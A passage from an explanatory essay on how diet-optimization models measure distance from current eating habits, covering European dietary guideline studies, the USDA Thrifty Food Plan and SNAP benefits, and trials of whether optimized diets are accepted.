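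With squared grams, the smallest change involves both foods, because each gram added to a food increases the distance more than the previous one. Each food should change in proportion to its fiber per gram, so beans rise by 80 grams and bread by 40. The distance is then 40² + 80² = 8,000, compared with 10,000 for beans alone and 40,000 for bread alone.

Squared relative distance also spreads the change across foods, but it measures each change as a percentage of current intake. Doubling bread adds 10 grams of fiber and doubling beans adds 1 gram, so the percentage increase is ten times as large for bread, at about 99 percent compared with 9.9 percent for beans. Current bean intake is only 10 grams, so beans increase by about a gram. If a is the amount of fiber per gram of a food and o is its current intake, the change in grams is proportional to a × o². When two foods have the same fiber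 per gram and people eat a tenth as much of one, that food gets a hundredth of the change of the other.

The answer can also depend on how finely the modeller divides the foods. Suppose the survey lists eleven kinds of bread, and the person eats about 18 grams of each. A 1 percent rise in any one of them supplies slightly less than 0.01 grams of fiber, so beans become the better choice. The linear relative model switches from 200 grams of bread to 100 grams of beans, although the person's current diet is the same. The linear model in grams would give the same answer either way.

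Nordman, Lassen and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Exploring healthy and climate-friendly diets for Danish adults* that their squared relative model is sensitive to how they grouped foods. Schäfer and colleagues found that dividing the German diet into anywhere from 83 to 927 groups did not change the results, but they tested this without nutrient goals, when a model has little reason to leave the observed diet. They expected grouping to have only a minor effect with nutrient goals but did not check.

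### Four formulas on one German diet

Schäfer and colleagues also compared the formulas while preparing Germany's 2024 dietary guidelines. They started from the average diet of 10,419 adults, divided into 255 food groups, and ran each formula with three lists of nutrient goals. The first list included nearly all the German reference values. For the second, modified list, they dropped the minimums for iodine, fluoride, copper and manganese because the data on them were poor, and adjusted the goals for fat, iron and alcohol. For the third, they kept the modified list but, where possible, used the amount that meets the needs of half the population instead of the amount that meets the needs of 97.5 percent.

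The choice of formula mattered much more than the choice of list. Linear relative distance changed 49, 46 and 37 food groups on the three lists. On the modified list, the four formulas compared as follows:

| | Linear relative | Linear grams | Squared relative | Squared grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food groups changed | 46 | 78 | 167 | 248 |
| Of these, groups that vanished | 20 | 58 | 18 | 101 |
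| Total change per day | 2,784 g | 464 g | 3,413 g | 673 g |
| Average change per group | 23% | 965% | 35% | 20,421% |

The last two rows can't show which formula is better, because each linear formula does best on the measure it minimizes. Linear grams has the smallest total in grams, and linear relative distance has the smallest average percentage. Schäfer and colleagues observed that the squared formulas spread their changes more widely but did not reduce total change. Under the same constraints, the squared formulas could not have produced a smaller total than the matching linear formula.

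The number of food groups removed is more informative. Removing a food that people eat at half a gram a day adds 0.5 to the distance in linear grams and only 0.25 in squared grams. In either relative formula, removing any food adds 1, however little of it people eat. Models that use either formula in grams can therefore remove foods eaten in tiny amounts while barely increasing the distance. Most of the groups that the squared grams models removed had an intake below a gram a day.

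When distance is measured in grams, the amount of a rarely eaten food can also increase by a very large percentage. Raising a food from 0.01 grams to 2 grams adds about 2 grams but is an increase of 19,900 percent. This is how a diet can change by a total of 673 grams and by an average of 20,421 percent.

The relative formulas have the opposite weakness. They put only a small penalty on each gram of change in foods and drinks that people already consume in bulk. The linear relative model changed six times as many grams as the linear grams model, and much of that was drink. Water from all food and drink rose from 2.9 liters a day to 4.6, because beverages can supply minerals without adding many calories. Few people would consider an extra 1.7 liters a day close to their current diet. Schäfer and colleagues note that other modellers deal with this by capping total food or drink.

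They nevertheless chose the linear relative formula for the German guidelines because they thought it would be easier to tell the public to make larger changes to a few common foods than to make small changes to many foods or give up some rare ones. That is a sensible reason when writing a guideline, since advice on 167 slight adjustments would be impractical. But advice that is easy to communicate may not lead to a diet people find acceptable, and Schäfer and colleagues wrote that only real-life studies could show which formula is best for acceptability. *Investigations of a multi-objective diet optimization model*, a later paper by Schäfer, Boeing and colleagues, keeps the same formula.

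### Dry tea or a great deal of coffee

The German models also had trouble with fluoride. On the first nutrient list, the goal was 3.5 milligrams a day, but the observed diet supplied only 1.1. The linear grams model met the goal with the food group "Tea leaves derivatives and tea ingredients", a dry, concentrated product of which the average German consumed less than 0.1 grams a day. The linear relative model used large amounts of coffee instead.

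Each result follows from the distance formula. The dry weight of tea excludes the brewing water, so a model that measures distance in grams can add a lot of tea while staying close to the current diet. In relative terms, though, raising tea from 0.1 to just 10 grams is a 9,900 percent increase. Germans already drank about 700 grams of coffee a day, so adding a large amount of coffee was a much smaller percentage change.

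Measured in grams, the diet with dry tea looks very close to what Germans eat. Its total change was 493 grams, less than a tenth of the 5,158 grams in the coffee version, because it relied on something that hardly anyone uses. Dantzig's model recommended vinegar because the vinegar's water content was recorded wrongly. Here the weights may all have been correct, but a gram of dry tea and a gram of brewed coffee are not comparable amounts of food. An optimizer can therefore exploit an oddity in the data even when the measured distance is small.

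The coffee diet was hardly better, since it contained 5.8 liters of water a day in food and drink, nearly twice the observed amount. The main problem here was the fluoride target, because the database was unreliable on the fluoride content of foods and the figures left out other sources, such as toothpaste. Dropping the minimums for fluoride and the other poorly measured nutrients made the diets more realistic under every formula. But the linear relative diet on the modified list supplied only 111 micrograms of iodine, against a recommended 193, and Schäfer and colleagues suggested that the final guidelines address the shortfall with advice on fortified salt.

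### Are many small changes easier to accept?

The usual argument for squaring is that people find small changes to many foods easier than a large change to one. Brink, van Rossum and colleagues (2019), in *Development of healthy and sustainable food-based dietary guidelines for the Netherlands*, illustrate this with a total change of 60 grams. Changing three food groups by 20 grams each gives a squared distance of 3 × 20² = 1,200, while changing one group by 60 grams gives 60² = 3,600. They add that squaring matches their advice to improve a diet in small steps.

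The arithmetic correctly describes how the formula behaves, but it isn't evidence of how people behave. Someone might well prefer swapping one food at breakfast to adjusting the amounts of a dozen. The advice to take small steps is also about the pace of change, and a person can make one large change gradually. Van Dooren's review likewise states that squared distance has advantages "when the goal is to find small changes on population level", and later modellers quote this, but the review does not compare the formulas on the same data.

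Schäfer and colleagues did compare them, and concluded that their results only partly supported the Dutch argument. With squared relative distance, the model did roughly what Brink and colleagues wanted, changing 167 groups and removing only 18. With squared grams, the formula the Dutch model used, it removed 101 groups. Those changes are hard to call small steps, although few people may mind losing a food if the average person eats only half a gram of it a day.

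The Dutch model was less exposed to this problem because it worked with broad food groups and set minimums for several of them, including vegetables, fish, nuts and legumes. Its changes were still not always small. Leonard and Kiely (2024) point out in *Can micronutrient requirements be met by diets from sustainable sources* that the optimized amount of vegetables for women aged 31 to 50 was three times the amount for men of the same age. Experts had to even out such differences before publishing the guidelines. Brink and colleagues had excluded processed meat, sugary drinks and refined grains from the model before running it, leaving about 15 percent of a person's calories for foods of that kind. For many people, keeping to that limit would change their diet more than any choice of distance formula would.

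### Why Danish legumes stayed at one gram

Squared relative distance avoids most of the deletions, but it can keep a diet from including more of a useful food. Nordman and colleagues used it to look for a healthy Danish diet with 31 percent lower emissions. The plant-rich diet behind Denmark's official guidelines achieves the same reduction and contains 40 grams of legumes a day, weighed dry. The average Danish adult ate 1 gram, and the optimized diet left that amount unchanged.

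The formula explains why, because raising legumes from 1 gram to 40 is an increase of 39 times the current amount and would add 39², or 1,521, to the distance. Removing a food group completely would add only 1. The model had 50 food groups, so if legumes are one of them, removing all the others would add just 49. The optimizer instead met its targets with more bread, milk and eggs, and cut beef and lamb from 51 grams to 5. Nordman and colleagues attribute the result to their modelling approach and say it doesn't mean legumes have no place in a sustainable diet.

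Nuts started almost as low, at 6 grams a day, but rose to 20 because Nordman and colleagues required at least that much for health reasons. They set no minimum for legumes. A minimum is therefore a simple remedy, but the modeller has to decide in advance which rare foods should have one.

The same feature affects how Nordman and colleagues scored the finished diets. Their departure score, the average percentage change across the 50 food groups, was 38 percent for the optimized diet and 169 percent for the official one. This gap is weaker evidence than it seems that the optimized diet is easier to adopt. On the rounded figures, and again counting legumes as one group, the rise in legumes from 1 gram to 40 accounts for about 78 of the official diet's 169 points. A food group that loses 90 percent of its current amount, as ruminant meat, soft drinks and alcohol did in the optimized diet, adds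 only 1.8 points.

Intake of a food can fall by at most 100 percent, but intake of a rarely eaten food can rise by much more than that. The score therefore counts a daily helping of lentils as a far greater disruption than giving up nearly all beef or beer. Nordman and colleagues say, however, that people may differ on which diet they find more acceptable.

Linear relative distance is less likely to keep a rare food at its current amount, because each extra percentage point of change adds the same penalty as the last. If the first is worth adding, the rest may be too. In the German comparison, the linear relative model on the modified list raised the combined group of legumes and nuts to its upper limit. The formula still tends to change common foods by more grams than rare ones. In describing their later model, Schäfer, Boeing and colleagues give the example of larger changes in drinking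 water than in legumes.

### Foods that nobody eats yet

A relative formula doesn't work for a food that is missing from the observed diet, because it would divide by zero. Fu and Irz (2025) faced this problem in *Designing Culturally Acceptable, Nutritious, and Low Environmental Impact Finnish Diets with Mycoprotein*. Mycoprotein is a meat alternative made from fungi and sold under the Quorn brand. They divided each change by the standard deviation of intake, which measures how much the amount varies from person to person, and squared the result. For mycoprotein, they used the average standard deviation of five common kinds of meat.

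This reduces the penalty for changing foods that some people eat a lot of and others hardly eat at all. In the bread and beans example, suppose the standard deviation is 100 grams for bread and 30 grams for beans. The model would then add about 147 grams of bread and 26 grams of beans, rather than 198 grams and 1 gram. This is more balanced and reflects that people who eat beans usually eat more than a spoonful.

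Fu and Irz compared their squared model with a linear relative one. In a nutritionally adequate diet for men, mycoprotein made up 24 percent of the meat group in the squared model and 44 percent in the linear model. As they tightened the limit on emissions, mycoprotein in the linear model stayed nearly constant until the reduction reached 30 percent, and then rose sharply. The amount of poultry also changed erratically, which they considered unrealistic. They concluded that squared models are better for studying new foods.

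Their strongest evidence for squaring is that it makes the model's diets more stable, which is an advantage whatever people think of those diets. The nutritional content and emissions of a new food are uncertain, and a linear model can switch abruptly from one food to another when an estimate changes slightly. With linear grams, for example, the person who needs fiber gets only beans if beans have slightly more fiber than bread, and only bread if they have slightly less. With squared grams, the person would get nearly equal amounts of both in either case.

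The comparison is weaker evidence about acceptability. The two models differed in how they scaled changes as well as in whether they squared them, since one divided changes by the standard deviation and the other by current intake. Fu and Irz also judged which diets looked realistic themselves and did not ask Finnish consumers.

Fu and Irz also gave each food a weight between 1 and 2, so that the model penalized increases in unpopular foods more than increases in popular ones. Without these weights, the share of mycoprotein in the squared model rose from 24 to 32 percent. Nordman and colleagues had suggested a similar approach, using a measure of how willing people are to change how much they eat of each food. Fu and Irz did not have such a measure, so they used current intake as a proxy for popularity. Because mycoprotein intake started at zero, it counted as the least popular food in its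 group.

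## What happened when the US government set food benefits with such a model?

The United States uses a smallest-change diet model to set food benefits. Its main food aid program, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps), had about 41.7 million participants in fiscal year 2024, according to Knudsen, Babb and colleagues (2025) in *An Analysis of the Affordability of Harvard, Mediterranean and DASH Eating Patterns*. SNAP's maximum benefit depends on the cost of the Thrifty Food Plan, a cheap and healthy model diet that the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) designs for a family of four: a man and a woman aged 20 to 50, a child aged 6 to 8 and a child aged 9 to 11.

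The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the plan in *Thrifty Food Plan* (2022). It reported that 36 percent of SNAP households received the maximum benefit in 2019 because they had no net income, so the benefit was effectively their whole food budget. In 1975, the plan replaced a diet that USDA had described as "a restricted diet for emergency use" and kept that diet's cost. For the next 45 years, USDA raised the cost only for inflation.

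The model finds the diet closest to an observed diet that meets a set of constraints. The diet must supply enough energy and nutrients, follow the national dietary guidelines on fruit, vegetables, grains, dairy and protein foods, and stay within a cost limit. USDA staff also add "practicality constraints", such as a cap on eggs, when a draft plan looks unrealistic.

### A formula that could not reach zero

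For the 2006 plan, USDA divided food into 58 groups and measured distance with logarithms. If oⱼ is the observed amount of group j, xⱼ is the planned amount and wⱼ is the share of food spending that goes to the group, the objective was to

minimize w₁(ln x₁ − ln o₁)² + w₂(ln x₂ − ln o₂)² + … + w₅₈(ln x₅₈ − ln o₅₈)²

The difference between two logarithms depends only on the ratio of the amounts, so doubling a food adds as much distance as halving it. Cutting a food by a given number of grams therefore adds more distance than increasing it by the same number. If people eat 100 grams of a food, adding 90 grams contributes 0.41 before weighting, and removing 90 grams contributes 5.3, about thirteen times as much.

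This is the opposite of the bias that kept Danish legumes at one gram. When the penalty uses logarithms, raising legumes from 1 gram to 40 adds only about 13.6 to it, but removing a food adds an infinite amount because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

The plan therefore had to include some of everything for everyone. *A critique of the objective function utilized in calculating the Thrifty Food Plan* (Babb, Knudsen and Robeson, 2019) points out that the plan assigned coffee and tea to infants. The formula also doesn't work if the observed amount is zero, so USDA had to adjust the data beforehand or the results afterwards.

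The formula didn't allow zero grams of a food, but it did allow a hundredth of a gram. Cutting a food from 100 grams to 1 gram adds 21 to the distance before weighting, and cutting it to 0.01 grams adds 85, which a small spending share can make negligible. In the plan for women aged 20 to 50, 33 of the 58 food groups came out below one gram. The formula ruled out zero coffee for an infant, which would have been harmless, yet it didn't preserve a meaningful amount of most foods.

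It isn't clear why USDA chose logarithms. One explanation Babb and colleagues report is that USDA wanted to penalize shortfalls from current consumption more than increases. The supervisor of the 2006 team told them that USDA used logarithms to put foods and drinks on a similar scale so that the software could find a solution. A 2006 review from within USDA had already concluded that the formula was "not accomplishing what it was specified to do".

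### Testing three simpler formulas

Babb and colleagues obtained USDA's data through a Freedom of Information Act request and tried three replacements: squared grams, linear grams and linear relative distance. They weighted each formula by spending share and kept the budget and the nutritional constraints. They ran all four models for men and women in three age ranges, then measured how far each plan was from actual consumption. The results for two of the six groups were:

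| | Women 20–50: average gap per food group | Women 20–50: groups under 1 g | Men 51–70: average gap per food group | Men 51–70: groups under 1 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual diet | | 4 | | 2 |
| USDA's logarithms | 66 g | 33 | 66 g | 9 |
| Squared grams | 61 g | 42 | 44 g | 34 |
| Linear grams | 58 g | 25 | 48 g | 30 |
| Linear relative | 58 g | 33 | 53 g | 21 |

All three replacements had a smaller average gap than USDA's formula in all six groups. They also had a lower root mean squared error, which gives more weight to large gaps. For the older men, this error fell from 142 grams with USDA's formula to 81 grams with squared grams.

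The comparison favors the replacements, however, because it measures closeness in grams, and USDA's formula minimized something else. Babb and colleagues' own counts also don't support their conclusion that all three replacements have "less sparsity" than USDA's model, meaning that they spread the diet over more foods. Squared grams left more food groups under one gram than USDA's formula did in all six populations, and linear grams left fewer in only one.

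None of the plans was close to what people ate. The women's observed diet weighed about 2.3 kilograms a day, including drinks. Even with the linear formulas, the increases and decreases added up to about 3.4 kilograms, much of it from replacing soft drinks and coffee with milk. For these women, the plans from the three simpler formulas contained no meat, poultry, fish, eggs or cheese, to the nearest gram, while USDA's plan contained about 140 grams of meat, poultry and fish. The meatless plans score as closer to the average American diet than USDA's plan because a gram of chicken counts no more than a gram of cola, though few people would call them closer. Babb and colleagues warn against treating their results as proposals for what people should eat.

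### The 2021 plan

USDA dropped the logarithms when it re-evaluated the plan in 2021. Poinsot, Maillot and Drewnowski (2023), in *Fresh Pork as Protein Source in the USDA Thrifty Food Plan 2021*, rebuilt the model and give its objective as

minimize w₁(x₁ − o₁)² + w₂(x₂ − o₂)² + …

where the weights are again shares of spending. Knudsen and colleagues, who obtained USDA's code, describe the same formula. It is the squared grams formula that Babb and colleagues had tested, and it allows zeros. USDA's stated reason was that squared differences are mathematically better behaved and lead more reliably to stable solutions. GAO found no analysis of the alternatives or of the change's economic effect. The 2021 plan also settles the question of infants' coffee directly, with a constraint that sets coffee and tea to zero for everyone under 20 and requires at least a cup a day for adults.

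The observed diet that the model started from also changed. According to Knudsen and colleagues, earlier versions used what the poorest Americans ate, and critics accused USDA of mistaking what poor people bought for what they preferred. The 2021 version used the diets of people who scored above the median for their age and sex on the Healthy Eating Index, a 100-point measure of how well a diet follows the national guidelines. These people still averaged only 54 to 62 points. The finished plans for the four family members scored between 93 and 98, so they ended up far from even this healthier baseline.

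The most important change was to the cost limit. A 2018 law required USDA to re-evaluate the plan by 2022 and every five years after that, using current prices, eating habits and dietary guidance. Wilde and Fryling's *Updated Interactive Thrifty Food Plan (TFP) Calculator* reports that USDA's researchers concluded the old limit was too low to buy an adequate diet, so they raised it until one became feasible. Knudsen and colleagues describe the procedure as adding one cent at a time to the daily cost for each age and sex group.

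The cost of the plan and the maximum benefit rose by 21 percent, the first increase beyond inflation since 1975. The family's food now cost $192.84 a week. GAO cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the new plan and higher food prices together would add $250 billion to $300 billion to SNAP spending from 2022 to 2031.

The effect on recipients seems to have been modest. Knudsen and colleagues cite a study by Leung and Wolfson that found no dramatic improvement in food security, diet quality or mental health among SNAP participants. Rising food prices had largely offset the increase in benefits.

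### Why closeness had so little influence

Although the model minimizes distance, USDA's procedure makes it behave almost exactly like Stigler's. If USDA raises the budget one cent at a time and stops at the first amount that buys an adequate diet, the resulting diet costs at most a cent more than the cheapest adequate one. Minimizing distance then affects only which diet in that one-cent range is selected.

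The earlier example of bread and beans shows how little choice this leaves. A person eats 200 grams of bread and 10 grams of beans, and must get 10 more grams of fiber without eating less of either food. Suppose bread costs 0.3 cents a gram and beans cost 0.4 cents. Fiber then costs 6 cents a gram from bread and 4 cents from beans, so the cheapest solution is to add 100 grams of beans for 40 cents.

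- With 60 cents to spend, all four formulas in the earlier comparison can return the diets they favored, which ranged from 100 extra grams of beans to 200 extra grams of bread.
- With 41 cents, the model can add at most 10 grams of bread and has to add at least 95 grams of beans.
- With 40 cents, every formula returns 100 grams of beans.

USDA's procedure would stop at 40 cents. The formula would still be in the program, but it would have nothing left to decide.

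The distance formula therefore had almost no effect on the benefit. The lowest feasible cost depends on prices and constraints, and it would be the same if the objective were to maximize distance. Current eating habits can affect it only through the constraints, several of which depend on what people eat. For example, the model caps many food groups at the 95th percentile of intake.

*Variations on the Thrifty Food Plan* (Zhao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) replicated the 2021 model and reached a similar conclusion. Only 29 of 97 food categories appeared in the solution, and the plans differed greatly from current consumption. The cost and food group constraints influenced the result more than the objective did. Zhao and colleagues ranked the constraints using Lagrange multipliers, rescaled to show how much the distance from current consumption would change if each limit moved by a given percentage.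 The cost limit ranked first, followed by constraints on energy and vitamin E, then particular food groups such as dairy.

The short list is mathematically expected. Minimizing distance from an existing diet normally keeps most of its foods, but a budget that barely covers the cheapest diet forces the same kind of corner solution that left only five foods in Stigler's problem.

A later experiment supports this explanation. USDA commissioned the research firm Mathematica to test other ways of calculating the plan. *A Feasibility Assessment of Alternative Approaches for Reevaluating the Thrifty Food Plan* (Bardin, Kranker and colleagues, 2026) replaced the distance formula with a demand system, a statistical model of how much people value different foods, and looked for the diet people would value most within the cost and nutrition constraints. The family's food cost $27.66 a day, compared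 with $27.60 under the existing method, and the selection of foods did not differ meaningfully. An economist might prefer the demand system in principle, since it estimates preferences instead of treating every gram alike, but the constraints had already determined most of the result.

Bardin and colleagues also asked nutritionists to write healthy, lower-cost menus for the same family, and these cost an average of $44.73 a day, about 60 percent more. The nutritionists did not have prices for every item as they worked, so they could probably have lowered the cost. Still, the gap resembles the one Stigler noticed between his diet and those of professional dietitians.

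The constraints don't always determine the whole plan. Coffee contributes few calories or nutrients, so the requirements barely limit how much of it a plan can contain. In the tests by Babb and colleagues, which used a fixed budget, women aged 51 to 70 received 81 grams of coffee a day with the linear grams formula and 557 grams with the linear relative distance formula. But for women aged 20 to 50, the two formulas gave amounts within a gram of each other for all 58 food groups.

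### What a larger budget would buy

Wilde and Fryling, at Tufts University, plot the daily cost of a woman's diet against its distance from current consumption. Along each curve, a larger budget allows a diet closer to what people eat. It never forces the diet further away, because the extra money can go unspent.

They draw four curves, each with more constraints than the last. The cheapest diet only has to provide enough calories. Adding nutrient requirements, then food group requirements, then practicality constraints raises the cost each time. The official plan is on the most expensive curve, with a cost limit of $6.83 a day for women aged 20 to 50, compared with $5.44 for 2015.

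Wilde and Fryling also mark an alternative plan that costs more than the official one but is closer to current consumption. The model doesn't determine which of the two is better. USDA chose the cheapest point on the curve, which is also the furthest from what people eat. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the benefit would have to be higher to pay for more familiar food, but could be lower if some food group constraints, such as those on dairy, were relaxed.

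### Eggs, breakfast and canned tuna

The constraints largely determine the benefit, so it matters who sets them and why. Some come from official nutrient standards and dietary guidelines, but USDA staff set the practicality constraints after looking at draft results. In early runs of the 2021 model, eggs were the only food selected from the meat, poultry and eggs group, so the staff capped them. Poinsot and colleagues list similar limits. Foods eaten at breakfast could supply no more than 23 percent of calories, and categories such as candy, sauces and soda could not exceed average intake by more than two standard deviations.

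These adjustments are the same kind of fix as Dantzig's cap on bouillon cubes. If the distance formula had kept the diet close to normal, staff would hardly have needed to cap eggs. GAO found that staff had made such adjustments in every previous re-evaluation, and that the 2021 report did not list them in detail.

Less visible choices had larger effects. USDA split many food categories into a cheaper and a more expensive part, with items at or below the 35th percentile of price in the cheaper part. This let the model select only from the cheaper part instead of using a single average price for the whole category. The distance formula adds the two parts together before comparing them with current consumption, so switching from expensive fruit to cheap fruit doesn't count as a change in diet.

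Without this split, the plan's cost would have risen by roughly 50 percent instead of 21 percent, according to figures USDA gave GAO. USDA had tested other cut-offs, but its report did not say which ones. The only reason it gave for choosing the 35th percentile was that a lower cut-off would have classed canned tuna and other common foods as expensive.

The plan also adds 5 percent to its cost to account for wasted food. An internal USDA memo described 10 percent as "conservative", and one study had found that even the most efficient households wasted about 9 percent. USDA kept the figure at 5 percent, partly to limit the plan's cost, though the published report did not give that reason.

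GAO examined eleven key decisions in the re-evaluation and found that none fully met its standards for economic analysis. USDA replied that the plan was not an economic analysis, which is hard to accept because the calculation's main output is a price. GAO mostly criticized missing reasons and records, so its findings don't show that the benefit was too high. The low allowance for waste and the split by price both made the plan cheaper. USDA has since acted on one of GAO's eight recommendations by publishing the model's code and data on its page for the *Thrifty Food Plan, 2021*.

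USDA also did not test the plan with real SNAP households before declaring it practical and consistent with how Americans eat, according to GAO's *Inflation and Rising Food Prices*. This gap is more relevant to whether people would eat the diet. Bardin and colleagues later tried to define the plan using the purchases of families of the right size and ages who already bought a healthy diet, but they found too few for a reliable estimate.

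### The cost limit returns

USDA had expected to publish the next re-evaluation in 2026, but in July 2025 the U.S. Congress (2025) changed the rules through section 10101 of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The 2021 plan remains the basis for benefits, and each October USDA adjusts its cost for inflation using the Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers. USDA may re-evaluate the foods in the plan from October 1, 2027, but is no longer required to. If it does, it "shall not increase the cost of the thrifty food plan".

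This reverses the logic of the 2021 re-evaluation, when USDA kept the requirements for an adequate diet and let the cost rise to meet them. Bardin and colleagues describe the task now as finding out whether a plan that reflects current guidance and eating habits can fit within the inflation-adjusted cost of the 2021 plan. That plan cost almost as little as its constraints allowed, which leaves very little room for added expense. If healthy food prices rise faster than consumer prices in general, or new guidelines call for more expensive foods, there may be no plan that meets the requirements within the cost limit.

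USDA would then have to loosen another constraint, as it did under earlier cost limits. Babb and colleagues report that the 2006 model had no solution for most of the population when they held sodium to the official limit of 2,300 milligrams a day. USDA had avoided this by using people's existing sodium intake as the limit wherever it was higher.

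## Does closeness to the current diet predict what people will accept?

Modellers who minimize distance from the current diet assume that people are more likely to adopt a diet that is closer to what they already eat. The best argument for this is that an existing diet reflects most of what a modeller would need to know. People chose it knowing what they like, what they can afford, how long they have to cook and what their children refuse to eat. Nobody could write all of that down as constraints, and Dantzig didn't even think to limit salt. Staying close to the existing diet preserves these choices without requiring the modeller to understand them, so the same formula can keep rice in a Japanese diet and bread in a German one.

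The assumption that people will more readily accept diets closer to their own is surely right at the extremes, since people do eat their current diets and nobody would eat 200 bouillon cubes a day. But an optimizer relies on it for much finer comparisons. Many diets may meet a model's targets, and the optimizer returns the one with the smallest distance from the current diet, even if another is only slightly further away. That diet is the most acceptable only if distance ranks the candidates in roughly the order people would. The four common distance formulas rank them differently, so they can't all match people's ranking.

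### How often modellers check

Only three of the 49 studies that Baungaard and colleagues reviewed assessed whether the finished diet was acceptable, and none did so by asking people to eat it. They used an index of how similar the new diet was to the old one, distance scores, or a comparison with current trends such as eating less meat. A similarity index can show that a model kept the diet similar, but not that people accept similar diets.

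About a quarter of the studies examined how their acceptability constraints or objectives affected the result. Without that check, a modeller can't tell whether they changed anything, and in the Thrifty Food Plan the distance formula changed almost nothing. In one study in the review, Yin and colleagues measured attitudes directly by asking people to rate, from 1 to 10, their willingness to change how much meat they ate. They treated low willingness as a sign that a change was unacceptable.

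Baungaard and colleagues note that some studies outside their selection criteria tested optimized diets with people. School meals suit such tests because a kitchen can serve the new menu and weigh the leftovers. *Interventions to Strengthen Environmental Sustainability of School Food Systems*, a scoping review, found 13 studies of more sustainable lunch menus, of which six looked at menus in use and five only modelled them. One modelling study, *Improving school lunch menus with multi-objective optimisation*, cut environmental impacts by up to 71 percent, partly by replacing beef and cheese dishes with fish and legumes. It left the question of whether students would accept the menus to future research.

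### Optimized lunches in three Swedish schools

A trial called OPTIMAT served schoolchildren an optimized lunch menu. Eustachio Colombo, Patterson and colleagues (2020), in *Sustainable and acceptable school meals through optimization analysis*, worked with three schools of 378 to 630 pupils each in one Swedish municipality. They started from a four-week lunch menu the schools had already served and converted its 40 recipes into a list of 147 foods. The model minimized linear relative distance from this list while meeting nutritional requirements and cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 40 percent. The amount of each food could fall by no more than 75 percent or rise by no more than 100 percent, and the amounts of milk and crisp bread stayed fixed.

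The optimized list met all the requirements, cost 11 percent less and changed the amount of each food by 15 percent on average. It contained 32 percent less meat and 7 percent more vegetables.

A professional meal planner turned the model's list of foods into dishes that resembled the old ones. The model had doubled the amount of potatoes, which the planner cut by 29 percent. The planner also added rye bread and tortillas, which weren't on the list. When school chefs expected many pupils to reject a meal, they made further changes, occasionally leaving out beans and twice replacing an entire main dish. The average change in the menus that the schools served was between 16 and 20 percent, and emissions were still about 40 percent lower.

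The schools served the old menu for four weeks in spring 2019 and, after a two-week break, the new menu for another four. Kitchen staff weighed the food every day, and pupils in grades 5 and 8 answered a questionnaire during each period. The researchers told pupils as little as possible about the change. According to *Barriers and facilitators to successful implementation of sustainable school meals*, a qualitative study of the trial, they wanted to avoid negative reactions that would affect the results.

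| | Plate waste per pupil, old → new menu | Food eaten per pupil, old → new menu | Pupils rating lunch good or very good, old → new menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| School 1 | 23 g → 24 g | 245 g → 264 g | 37% → 30% |
| School 2 | 32 g → 35 g | 337 g → 324 g | 35% → 30% |
| School 3 | 39 g → 32 g | 286 g → 201 g | 36% → 42% |

Eustachio Colombo and colleagues found no statistically significant change in any of these measures, and concluded that optimization can improve school meals without harming consumption or increasing waste. This is encouraging, especially for such a large cut in emissions. But School 3 deserved more attention, because the average amount eaten per pupil there fell by 30 percent, and the 95 percent confidence intervals for the two periods don't overlap. The researchers' test allowed for a separate trend in each four-week period, which makes its estimates imprecise. Some of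 the fall may also come from counting pupils by the number of plates used, which rose from 313 to 368 a day. Still, the total amount eaten at the school fell from 86 to 73 kilograms a day. Pupils there rated the new menu slightly higher than the old one, so it isn't clear what happened.

The old menu was also a low standard for comparison. The new menu did about as well, but before the change, 71 percent of the pupils surveyed had said that school lunches rarely or never tasted good.

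The trial is better evidence that schools can use an optimized menu than that closeness to the old menu makes a new one acceptable. It had no control group and, more importantly, did not test a menu that met the same targets but differed more from the old one. If pupils had accepted such a menu equally well, minimizing the difference would not have improved acceptance. The planner and chefs may also account for much of the result, since they removed or adjusted what they thought children would refuse.

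Eustachio Colombo and colleagues contrast their result with a compulsory weekly vegetarian day in Helsinki's schools, after which fewer pupils took school lunch, those who did ate less, and plate waste rose. They suggest that keeping their menu close to the old one may explain the difference. That is plausible, but the Helsinki policy also removed a choice, and pupils knew about the policy. In another Finnish experiment that they cite, pupils took more of a free daily vegetarian dish only after a campaign about sustainable eating. The dish was equally far from their usual lunch before and after the campaign, so something other than distance caused the increase.

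### Asking people which changes they would make

Bianchi, Huneau and colleagues (2018), in *A clear trade-off exists between the theoretical efficiency and acceptability*, directly compared smaller and larger departures from a diet. They simulated improvements to the diets of 344 French women of childbearing age, using the nutritional requirements of early pregnancy. At each of ten steps, an algorithm made the single change that most improved a 100-point nutrition score. The researchers ran it three times, allowing different kinds of change each time.

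They then showed some of the most effective changes to pregnant women in an online survey and analyzed the responses of 106 women. Each woman answered yes or no to the statement "I might apply this dietary change to my diet once a week", once when she first saw the change and again after a week to think about it.

| Kind of change | Gain in nutrition score after ten changes | Average probability of intending to make a change |
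|---|---|---|
| Eat more or less of a food already in the diet | 9.8 points | 0.51 |
| Swap a food for another in the same subgroup | 14.8 points | 0.22 |
| Swap a food for one from the same broad group, or one eaten at the same time | 23.9 points | 0.1 |

This supports closeness in a broad sense, because women were most willing to adjust foods they already ate and least willing to introduce unfamiliar kinds of food. It also shows what the preference costs, since the most acceptable changes improved nutrition the least. Bianchi and colleagues fitted a curve to the 29 changes they analyzed:

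probability of intending to make the change = 0.43 / gain in nutrition score

On this curve, a change that does twice as much good is half as likely to appeal to people, so the expected benefit is the same for every change. The curve explains about half of the variation, and individual changes are widely scattered around it.

The results give less support to the distances that modellers usually calculate. Many models add up the changes in each food group, so a swap within a group counts as no change. Yet women were less than half as willing to make a swap within a subgroup as to change how much of a food they ate. Willingness also varied widely within each kind of change. For example, the probability of intending to change an amount ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the food and whether the change was an increase or a decrease.

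Saying yes in a survey is much easier than changing a diet, so these probabilities are likely too high as predictions of what women would do. The women also considered only one change at a time, to be made once a week. A diet from an optimization model may require dozens of changes every day, and people could accept each change on its own but reject them all together.

Some pregnant women in *Perceptions of Tailored Dietary Advice to Improve the Nutrient Adequacy* liked changing the amounts they ate because their shopping list stayed the same. Others found it hard because they didn't know how much they ate. "My problem is that I do not weigh what I eat," one said. Some associated eating less with being on a diet, and some worried that eating more would make them gain weight. The difficulty of judging amounts weakens the argument that many small changes are easier to accept than a few large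 ones, since someone without kitchen scales would struggle to adjust dozens of foods slightly.

### What a sum over foods leaves out

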